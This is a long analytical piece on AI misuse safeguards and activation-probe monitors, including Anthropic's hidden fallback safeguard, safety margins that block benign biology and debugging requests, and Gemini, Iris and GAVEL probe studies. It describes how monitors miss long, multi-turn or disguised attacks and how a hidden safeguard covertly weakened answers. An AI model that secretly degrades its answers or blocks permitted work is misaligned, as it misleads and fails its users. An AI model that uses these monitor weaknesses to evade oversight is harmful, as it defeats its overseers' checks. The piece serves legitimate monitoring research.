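Anthropic backed down almost immediately. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be targeted more narrowly, which would let it ship quickly "with very few false positives". It called the choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and the API would return a reason. Willison welcomed the notice but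 wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals, which it has not done.

The revised card still describes how the hidden version affected the model. Anthropic, which studies whether its models might have welfare, reports that early prototypes caused "apparent distress" in running copies of Mythos 5 by making its reasoning fail repeatedly. Anthropic then tracked distress through the model's behaviour and internal probes, and found no increase with the version it launched. In interviews about the safeguards, Mythos 5's answers raised various concerns, and Anthropic considers the central ones to have been resolved by launch. The answers favoured the later, visible version but still expressed some concerns.

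This is informative even to readers who doubt that a language model can suffer. A safeguard meant to make answers somewhat less useful at first broke the model's reasoning in a way its developers could see. The evidence that they fixed it comes partly from distress probes, whose labels need the same checks as any other probe's.

### Finding false positives without user reports

Notifying users that a safeguard has fired is itself a safeguard, because they can check whether it fired correctly. A user who is told that a weaker model answered has the prompt that triggered the switch and knows what the request was for, whereas Anthropic has only the text. Knowing the purpose matters a great deal for a rule about frontier AI development, because a student and a competitor can send the same question about distributed training.

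Users rarely complain about a change they can't see, as in the pharmacist's case, and the complaints they do make are hard to interpret. Suppose a safeguard weakens the answers to 300 requests in a million, 100 of them by mistake. If the change is visible and one in ten of those 100 users objects, the operator receives ten reports that name the safeguard. If the change is hidden, users can only complain about a poor answer. Should 1% of all requests lead to such a complaint, the operator gets about 10,000 complaints, of which perhaps one concerns a mistaken trigger. The operator could find that complaint by checking its log of triggers, but still couldn't easily tell whether the safeguard or the model's ordinary limits had made the answer poor.

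An operator can also audit its own logs. Anthropic now keeps all traffic for Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. This helps, but a reviewer with a transcript has to guess at a purpose that the user could have stated. The prediction of "very few false positives" was therefore unusually hard to check because the safeguard was hidden. The safeguard also ran so briefly that there will probably never be a good estimate of its error rate.

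The safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to measure the model reliably. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test, put harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 for comparison, and counted refusals. It could count them only because blocks are visible. The result may also go out of date, since Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* makes the same point about capability scores. Scores from tests with the safeguards on can change whenever the safeguards do, while tests without them measure a model the public can't use. If the hidden safeguard had stayed in place, a low score on a machine-learning test could have reflected either the model's own limits or the safeguard weakening its answers.

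Anthropic's argument for hiding the safeguard deserves more credit than it got. Each notice gives useful feedback to anyone trying to get past the safeguard, and a developer may respond by making the trigger broader. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service handles a million requests a month. A hidden safeguard makes 100 mistakes a month, and the rate never falls because nobody reports them, so it makes 1,200 in a year. A visible one makes 500 a month for two months, until its developer uses the complaints to cut the rate by 85%, to 75. It still makes more mistakes over the year, 1,750 in total.

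Hiding the intervention is still the worse choice if a hidden mistake is about one and a half times as harmful as a visible one, which seems very likely. A visible mistake irritates the user and leaves them with an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. A hidden one may put a flawed design into somebody's training system, and it gives every other user a reason to distrust answers that the safeguard never touched.

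### The safety margin

Making the safeguard visible led to more false positives. Anthropic's spokesperson had told Goldman that this might happen while the company refined its classifiers. Many of the false positives on Fable 5 were deliberate, though.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls a "safety margin". Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so an attack is still blocked if a classifier slightly underestimates its danger. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

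Suppose scores for harmless security questions follow a bell curve around −4 with a standard deviation of 2, and scores for harmful ones follow a bell curve around +1 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A threshold at 0 catches 75% of the harmful questions and blocks 2.3% of the harmless ones. Lowering it to −1.5 catches 95% of the harmful questions but blocks 10.6% of the harmless ones, more than four times as many as before.

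The tradeoff is worse if the score mostly tracks security vocabulary, because a wider margin then catches technical-sounding requests instead of borderline ones.

In a later description of its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Dual-use skills are those that both attackers and defenders need. Anthropic intends to block the first two groups. It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests as part of the margin, and expects to block some benign ones by mistake, such as debugging and reading logs. The high-risk group includes professional penetration testing, and Anthropic says that whether such work is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. Neither can be reliably established from the conversation, so blocking these requests for everyone until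 there is a way to verify customers is a sensible policy.

The margin also makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. In the redeployment post, harmless requests that the margin catches count as false positives. In the system card for the next model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under that definition, a company can reduce its false positives by broadening what it intends to block, so a lower reported rate may not mean that fewer harmless requests are blocked.

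### Stricter in July, narrower in August

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

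Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. It lists debugging as a benign use, so the change added mistakes on requests that the classifiers are supposed to leave alone. By the company's account, the benefit was also modest, because weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the report. Automatic safeguards can easily get worse in this way, because a single publicised miss creates strong pressure to widen the trigger, while the new false alarms are spread across thousands of programmers who each have little to complain about.

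Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked because Anthropic judged that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (Claude Opus 5 as of the update), so drug developers gained little from the change.

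Anthropic got this result by retraining the classifier, not by moving a threshold. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution and built new training data from them. Much of the original problem lay in the label, because the classifier had accurately learned to recognise biology in general rather than dangerous biology.

If the mix of requests stayed the same and the update let nothing dangerous through, the 85% figure means that at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were triggered by requests Anthropic was later willing to allow. The company checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish detection rates from before and after the update, so it is unknown how many more of these requests, if any, the new classifier misses.

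### Fable 5.1

The next model, Fable 5.1, arrived on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it again confirms that an activation probe runs on all traffic for cybersecurity. The description of the traffic that the probe flags and escalates has changed from "suspicious" to "cyber related", which is more modest and probably more accurate.

Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, but it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Part of this reduction comes from a policy change. Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders often need to do, but the safeguards still block it from searching compiled programs for them, which Anthropic associates more with attackers.

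Anthropic also sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many of those the safeguards of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Real sessions are better evidence than invented prompts, but the language model that classified them as harmless had no more access to the users' purposes than the safeguards did.

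The restriction on frontier AI development remains, with a visible switch to Opus 5. When Anthropic ran its automated behavioural audit on Fable 5.1 with the fallbacks active, several measures of good conduct got slightly worse, because the model that took over was somewhat less well aligned, though also less capable of causing harm.

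## Google's Gemini probes and inputs unlike the training data

Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology false alarms two months after launch, after users had already run into them. To find such errors earlier, a developer has to guess how live inputs will differ from the training examples. This difference, called distribution shift, is the central problem in Kramár and colleagues' work on Google's Gemini. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Then they tested the probes on prompts that were far longer than the training examples, ran over several turns or disguised an attack.

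### The task and the data

Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, many of which look like ordinary programming. The training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts, 41 attacks spread over several turns, and no long prompts. To make long prompts for testing, the researchers combined short requests, some harmful and some harmless, with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The ordinary short prompts in the test set all concerned coding and came from a different Google product than those in the training set.

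Each probe reads a single layer halfway through Gemini, whereas Claude's probe reads every layer. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by minimising a weighted error on a separate set of prompts. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as heavily as a miss, because they considered occasional mistakes there acceptable. This weighting makes sense for a product whose users mostly don't work on security, but it leaves security engineers with the most false alarms.

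### How a long prompt hides a short request

The probes differ mainly in how they turn many token scores into one. The simplest linear probe averages them. An attention probe first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which gives a vector y_j for token j, and then takes a weighted average:

score = Σ_j a_j · (v·y_j), where a_j = exp(q·y_j) / Σ_k exp(q·y_k)

Training adjusts both v, which determines how harmful a token looks, and q, which determines how much it counts. The new design, MultiMax, uses the highest token score instead of an average:

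score = max_j (v·y_j)

(The real attention and MultiMax probes run several of these calculations in parallel and add up the results.)

Suppose a harmful request contains 50 tokens that score +6, every other token scores −2, and the system fires when the probe's score is above 0. Suppose also the attention probe gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one.

| Rule | Score in a 100-token prompt | Score in a 900,000-token prompt |
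| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | +2.00 | −1.9996 |
| Attention | +5.92 | −1.96 |
| Maximum | +6.00 | +6.00 |

In the long prompt, the average is almost the same as it would be without a harmful request. Attention helps little, because 50 tokens with 100 times the weight make up only about 0.6% of the total.

Taking the maximum score solves this, but then any harmless token can cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10 million chance of scoring above 0, a harmless 100-token prompt triggers the system 0.001% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt triggers it 8.6% of the time.

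Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. With equal weights, a window with one stray token at +6 and nine at −2 averages −1.2, while the 50-token request still scores +6 because it fills whole windows.

### Error rates for each kind of input

The table gives results for five of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same inputs. "Rolling" is the preferred probe, and "Evolved" came from an automated search.

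| Test inputs | Average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling | Evolved | Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **False alarms** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 19.7% |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
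| **Missed attacks** | | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Disguised by an automated attacker | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% |

A team that tested the attention probe only on short prompts would have seen nothing alarming, yet it missed 88% of the long attacks. Its false alarm rate gave no warning either, because it didn't flag a single long coding prompt. (The paper's text describes this probe as firing too often on long inputs, but its results show the opposite.)

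MultiMax missed almost no long attacks and flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. Other variants did much worse, and one flagged 82%. A linear probe that took the highest moving average of its token scores caught 98% of long attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The percentages for those conversations suggest the test set contained only 61 of them, so small differences there mean little.

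These rates are for a probe at one threshold. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, the preferred probe's false alarms on ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but its misses on disguised attacks rose from 42% to 70%.

Probes can instead be trained on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. But training cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. The main advantage of the new designs is that they get similar results from short training examples.

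### Designs from an automated search

The evolved probe came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it produced about 2,500 designs. The researchers estimate that the search closed about half the gap in test error between the original probe and a perfect one. Both designs that they kept take maxima over tokens, which is also the idea behind MultiMax.

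The evolved probe is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because although its weights came from short prompts, AlphaEvolve scored candidate designs partly on long ones and so favoured designs that handled length well. It also didn't clearly beat the hand-designed rolling probe, which came out ahead 51% of the time when the researchers resampled their training runs. On 12 public classification datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source, the plain attention probe did as well as the evolved ones. Taking a maximum seems to help with long inputs specifically rather than in general.

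### A second model for uncertain cases

The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower one, treats prompts above the upper one as attacks, and sends only those in between to a language model. In Claude's cascade, every high-scoring exchange goes to the second stage. Gemini's design saves more computation, but a security engineer's harmless question gets no second check if it scores above the upper threshold. Like any cascade that allows low-scoring prompts without further review, it also never reviews attacks that score below the lower threshold.

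Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can send fewer than 10% of prompts to the language model and still miss fewer attacks than the language model alone. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. This is possible because the two stages, like those in Claude's cascade, make different mistakes. For example, Flash flagged 14% of harmless short security questions, while the rolling probe flagged 7%. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse.

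The saving is large enough to be convincing, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because the error bars for most settings overlap. The paper also gives two figures for the share of prompts its best cascade sends to Flash, 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

According to the paper, these findings "informed the successful deployment" of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. The paper doesn't disclose which design Google chose, how often the probe flags live traffic, or what happens when it does. The rolling probe on its own flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, which would be far too many to block automatically if attacks are rare.

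### Holding out whole datasets

Kramár and colleagues tested shifts in the input data that they expected. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examines how well a probe performs on sources that its developers did not prepare it for. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The study uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary business text and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or documents that an agent reads.

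Researchers usually train a probe on part of each dataset and measure its accuracy on the rest. Fomin instead trained a linear probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in Fomin's, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

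Accuracy on individual datasets fell by 1 to 25 points. The probe correctly classified 99.2% of Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, but 82.6% when it didn't, which means it flagged about one ordinary office email in six.

A probe can do well on the usual test just by identifying which dataset a prompt came from, because eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. The activations contain enough information to do this, since a second classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its sparse-autoencoder features 96.6% of the time. But a gap of 12.5 points remained on datasets that mix both kinds of prompt, so identifying the dataset can't be the whole explanation.

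Fomin also measured how much each feature's weight depends on particular datasets:

r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Here w_j is the weight of feature j after training on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. If a weight of 2.0 drops to 0.06 without one dataset, r_j is 0.03, and Fomin found a feature that lost this much. When features with r_j below 0.5 are counted as shortcuts, they make up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B. The shortcut rate depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

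Deleting the 14 shortcut features changed Llama's AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features supplied much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcut features cause the gap. Deleting the directions that best identified the datasets lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas deleting random directions had almost no effect. Apparently some of the information that identifies a source also helps to identify an attack, so developers can't simply remove it. Fomin tried seven standard remedies in total, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

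### Phrasing and vocabulary

Wang and colleagues found much larger losses with narrower training data. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. In one of the worst cases, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 99.4% on data like its training data but detected only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, which it was not trained on. It correctly classified 94.6% of harmless instructions from other datasets, so it was labelling almost everything new as harmless. An automatic system built on this probe would hardly ever have fired, so it would have seemed to work well.

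Phrasing is part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues had shown that probes flagged harmful-sounding questions even when the questions were about bread instead of bombs. When the researchers also reworded these harmless questions, the share that a Llama-3.1-8B probe classified correctly rose from 21% to 96%. But when they asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on two harmful and two harmless datasets. As in Schwarz's experiments with matched pairs, the models could make the distinction, but the probe had not learned it in training.

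He and colleagues attribute another part of the problem to weak supervision, in which one label covers a whole exchange. Exchanges in their weapons data average about 3,000 tokens. To keep a few alarming words from deciding the result, their method averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens and penalises uneven scores in harmless exchanges. The windows overlap, so a single token can appear in all eight, but it has only a sixteenth of the weight in each window's average.

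They compared this with several earlier designs, including Gemini's rolling probe, which they retrained on their own data. Their measure summarises detection at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with 100 as a perfect score. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, where the harmless examples were general chatbot conversations, the rolling probe scored 93 and the new method 96. In another test, where all the conversations were about biology, the rolling probe scored 20 and the new method 68. A developer who ran only the first test would have seen little difference between the two.

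He and colleagues also wrote 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, around 64 terms associated with biological weapons. Every probe did worse on these prompts, as did a language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier, so reading text instead of activations doesn't prevent the problem.

Fomin's comparison with text classifiers also gave mixed results. The held-out probe caught 53% of injections hidden in outside material at a false positive rate of 3.7%, while LlamaGuard, a text classifier from Meta, caught 27% at a false positive rate of 3.0%. For direct harmful requests, the probe caught 65% and LlamaGuard 97%. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, the company's summary of the work, includes a table in which Llama caught 85% of direct harmful requests when prompted to judge the inputs, while the probe caught at most 70%. This contradicts the summary's claim that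 prompting Llama works worse than probing it in every category.

### How much of the loss developers can recover

The worst results come from probes trained on data with very little variety. Wang and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught between 15% and 42% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Fomin's probe on the same model was not trained on AdvBench either, but it was trained on all the other datasets in Fomin's collection and caught 91%. Part of that gain probably comes from similar harmful requests in those datasets. The gain was smaller on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where Wang and colleagues' probes caught between 8% and 29% and Fomin's caught 43%.

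Better ways of combining token scores cut missed attacks on long prompts from 88% to 3%. A second stage can then remove many of the remaining false alarms. Zenity Labs recommends using its own probe as one part of a cascade, because the probe alone flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts at the standard threshold. The critics and the developers largely agree about how to use a probe, but they disagree more about how much to trust a good test score.

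Several distribution shifts remain unsolved. Multi-turn attacks got past Gemini's rolling probe 26% of the time and past Flash 14%. The training data included only 41 such examples, so more data might help the probe considerably. Attackers who adapt to the defence are a harder problem, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to stop such attackers.

He and colleagues' method still raises false alarms on long expert conversations, because sustained technical discussion can produce high scores in many windows. Most of their probes also flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a video game about spreading a disease.

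A probe's performance on new sources of data is unpredictable even when the attack stays the same. Fomin tested probes on a set of injections against agents that had been held out of training, and they caught 98.9% of the injections on Llama-3.1-8B but none on Qwen-3.5-2B. A developer who reuses a probe's training recipe on a new model therefore has to repeat the tests on unfamiliar data as well.

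The Gemini experiments also tested probes only on prompts, so they don't show whether a probe could recognise harm partway through the model's output, when an agent may already have started to act.

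## Stopping an agent in the middle of its work

A probe that screens prompts gives its result before the model has done anything. An agent may then work for hours, running commands and changing live systems, and a harmless first request can lead to harmful ones later. In late 2026 several developers described monitors that score every token of such a session and can interrupt it at any point. One of the best documented is Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its model Beam and presented in November in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*.

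### A probe with a memory

For each token, Iris compresses 5,120 activations from one layer of Beam into 64 features. It uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers, and computes the score from that memory. The memory is a minGRU, a simplified recurrent network, which updates each number like this:

m_t = (1 − g_t)·m_{t−1} + g_t·c_t

Here c_t is new content and g_t is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value it replaces. The network calculates both from the current token. Claude's probe smooths its scores with a formula of the same form, but with a fixed α in place of the gate. If α is 0.1, a token loses half its influence within seven tokens. A learned gate can stay near 0 through thousands of tokens of program output, then rise toward 1 when the user gives a new instruction. The same command to overwrite a file can therefore score differently depending on what the user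 asked for earlier.

A probe without this memory caught 83.3% of harmful passages where Iris caught 93.1%, though it also flagged slightly fewer harmless ones.

### A label for every step

To show the probe where harm occurs, Reflection AI had a language model divide each training conversation into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. The model then considered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk and labelled it harmful or harmless only if all plausible answers led to the same verdict. The training set contains just over a million labelled chunks.

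Training a probe with a single label for the whole conversation doesn't teach it to score refusals low. Suppose a user asks for ransomware and the model declines. The conversation is labeled 1 because it contains a harmful request, and most refusals occur in conversations with that label. The table shows the training penalty for two possible probes, using the softmax-weighted loss from Claude's probe, with one score for the request and one for the refusal.

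| Scores | One label for the conversation | One label per chunk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request +4, refusal −4 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Request +4, refusal +4 | 0.018 | 2.02 |

With one label, the probe that also fires on the refusal has a very slightly lower loss than the one that doesn't. If the loss gave both parts equal weight, the difference would be much larger, at 0.018 against 2.02, and would train the probe to fire on refusals.

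Reflection AI tested this by training pairs of probes that differed only in their labels. It scored them from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, counting only false positive rates up to 10%. In one pair, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 at detecting harmful requests and 0.86 at detecting harmful assistance, while the probe trained on conversation labels scored 0.65 and 0.62. But the probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.96 to the other's 0.94. A developer who tested only on whole conversations would therefore choose the probe that is much worse at detecting when to interrupt.

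Chunk labels don't completely solve the problem. Iris flagged 0.8% of the chunks in harmless conversations, but 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful conversations.

### Agreement with the judge

Reflection AI set the thresholds so that each monitor would flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. The table compares Iris at that setting with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text.

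| What Reflection AI counted | Iris | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful single requests detected (CyberSecEval) | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless single requests flagged (CyberSecEval) | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged (SWE-chat) | 0.56% | 0.03% |

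The 20-point lead is a lead in locating harm. At noticing that a conversation contains harm somewhere, the two monitors are almost level.

The same judge labelled the training and test chunks, so 93.1% measures agreement with that judge. Iris learned from a million of the judge's decisions, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. On CyberSecEval, a Meta test that the judge didn't label, Iris's lead in detection shrank to three points and it flagged about twice as many harmless requests. That comparison isn't decisive either, because CyberSecEval consists of isolated requests and Iris learned from long agent sessions.

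The researchers also read some of the supposedly harmless chunks that Iris had flagged in harmful conversations, and many appeared to contain harm that the judge had missed. If so, Iris's true false alarm rate is lower than 21%, but the labels used to calculate the other chunk figures also contain errors.

For an automatic stop, the timing of the first alert matters as much as the detection rate. Of 2,828 harmful test conversations, Iris first fired during the first harmful chunk in 1,586, before it in 279 and after it in 795; it never fired in the other 168. In 28% of cases, a stop would therefore have come after the first harmful chunk. These figures are more informative than the average of 27 turns that Anthropic reported for Fable 5 on ExploitBench, because they show when the alert came relative to the harm. But all of these alerts were on recorded conversations, and Reflection AI reports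 no results from stopping live agents.

### Errors multiply with every token

Gao's formula for the chance of a false alarm over many steps, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives high rates when every token is a step. If a probe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on each token, and the errors are independent, a session of 10,000 tokens has a 9.5% chance of a false stop.

Real errors tend to cluster because neighbouring tokens share a subject. The last column assumes that errors affect either every token in a block of 100 or none of them, with the same average error rate per token.

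| Session length | False stop, independent errors | False stop, errors in blocks of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 tokens | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 tokens | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 99.995% | 9.5% |

Clustering therefore reduces the number of sessions that a probe stops by mistake, but it can concentrate the mistakes on a few people. If one session in 1,000 concerns a topic on which the probe misfires at 1% of tokens, and the probe never misfires elsewhere, the average error rate is still 1 in 100,000 tokens, and only 0.1% of sessions end wrongly. But the people who work on that topic lose every long session, and restarting doesn't help. Smoothing the scores wouldn't remove long runs of errors either.

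Iris's results on SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, show how low the error rate has to be. At least 339 of the 3,217 harmless sessions were longer than 128,000 tokens. A probe that made independent errors on 1 in 100,000 tokens would have stopped about 245 of those long sessions. Iris flagged only 18 of the 3,217 sessions. If its errors were independent, its error rate was at most about 1 in 2.4 million tokens.

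Reflection AI chooses its thresholds based on the share of whole conversations flagged rather than a per-token rate. This is the right quantity to control, but it still varies with who is using the service. At the same setting, Iris flagged 6.9% of the harmless conversations in its deployment data, about twelve times the rate on SWE-chat. A stricter setting cut that to 1.3%, but detection of harmful conversations from the same source fell from 92.5% to 72.7%.

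### When the score comes late or not at all

A monitor can prevent harm only if its score arrives before the output leaves the system. In Reflection AI's speed test, the receiving software withheld each token until Iris had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, throughput fell by 0.6% when the probe ran on a fifth GPU, separate from the four that ran Beam. Because of the extra GPU, throughput per GPU fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs instead, throughput fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

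A probe can also crash or hang, and operators have to decide in advance what happens then. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that makes them state this choice in a configuration file. The library supplies no probes, but delivers activations to whatever probe the operator has trained.

An inline probe runs as part of generation, which pauses until the probe returns a result, so the probe can abort the request. An asynchronous probe works from a queue while the model keeps generating, so it can only observe and report. If it falls behind, the library discards the oldest queued activations by default. In Khatri's test of this default, a deliberately slow probe processed 479 of 1,008 activations while the model ran at about its normal speed. When Khatri set the queue to keep everything, throughput fell by 53%. The library counts the activations it discards, and operators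 should check that count before concluding from an uneventful log that nothing went wrong.

An operator can give an inline probe a time limit, for example 250 milliseconds. If the probe exceeds it, the system either continues (fail-open) or aborts the request (fail-closed). Khatri suggests failing open for monitors of answer quality, and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a truncated answer.

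If a system runs a probe at every token and fails closed, stopping the agent whenever the probe fails, the risk of a needless stop grows with session length, just as it does with false alarms. If a probe misses its time limit once in 10,000 calls, a 10,000-token session has a 63% chance of being stopped even if no reading is suspicious.

Undercurrent includes a circuit breaker for probes that have broken down completely. After five consecutive timeouts or errors, it puts the probe into a mode with no time limit and logs a warning. A fail-closed probe then no longer aborts requests because of timeouts, but according to Khatri, the model waits for as long as the probe takes. Any successful call resets the count, so occasional faults like those in the example would almost never trip the breaker. A probe that misreads every pharmacist's question wouldn't trip it either, because it still returns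 a result promptly each time.

Serving many users at once makes stopping less precise. On vLLM, a widely used serving engine that processes requests in batches, the model writes at least one more token after an abort, and pausing for one probe delays every request in the batch. One extra token is harmless in most text, but it could complete a command. An operator can keep that command from running by holding each command until the final score arrives.

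Undercurrent is at version 0.1, and Khatri measured its speed only with GPT-2, a small 2019 model, on a laptop. In a demonstration, a probe trained on toxic comments gave an insult a score of 0.991 and ended the request after one blank line. Khatri warns that no probe should be the only safety control.

### Requiring several readings at once

Iris reduces everything it has processed to one harm score. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) instead trains a detector for 23 narrower concepts, such as "threaten", "taxation" and "create content", and combines them in written rules. Its rule for fake tax collectors fires if the detector has found both a threat and taxation, so a question about tax law that contains no threat does not trigger it.

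GAVEL's rules can stop the model, replace its answer or steer its activations, but the researchers tested only whether the rules fire correctly. An ordinary activation classifier trained on whole categories of misuse raised false alarms on 35% of harmless conversations that resembled phishing, while GAVEL raised none. Across nine categories, GAVEL's false positive rate never exceeded 2% in the main results, but for one category the main results give 0% and an appendix gives 14%. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, which probably made the test easier. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of conversations in UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, which is far too many for an automatic stop.

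One likely reason is that, in most of the experiments, a concept counts as present if it has been detected anywhere in the conversation so far. Suppose two concepts each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being falsely detected at each token. After 10,000 tokens, each has a 9.5% chance of having been falsely detected, and the chance that both have is only 0.9%. After 100,000 tokens, the chance that both have is 40%. Correct detections can also combine misleadingly, for example when a user asks about a tax return in the morning and drafts a villain's threats for a novel in the afternoon. Rozenfeld and colleagues mention the option of counting detections over a shorter period.

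A written rule can also be too broad even if every reading is faithful. GAVEL's rule against election propaganda fires when "create content" and "electoral politics" occur together, a combination that also describes a neutral school worksheet on how voting works. An operator can see this problem by reading the rule, and can change the rule without retraining the detector. When a rule fires, the operator can also see which words set off each concept, which a single harm score does not show. GAVEL was still a research project when its developers took it to the Black Hat security conference in summer 2026, according to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026).

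### Work left half done

Ending an agent's session partway through a task leaves the actions it has already taken in place. If the agent has renamed a function in 25 of 40 files, the program won't run, but a programmer can restore the old version in a minute. If it has paid an invoice but hasn't recorded the payment, the next agent may pay the invoice again.

Interrupting a harmful task late can also be worse than interrupting it early. In one of Reflection AI's examples, a user presents a destructive request as routine removal of an old billing system. Before the agent issues the command, Iris flags the instruction to overwrite the accounts. The same alert two commands later would have protected whatever remained but would not have undone the damage.

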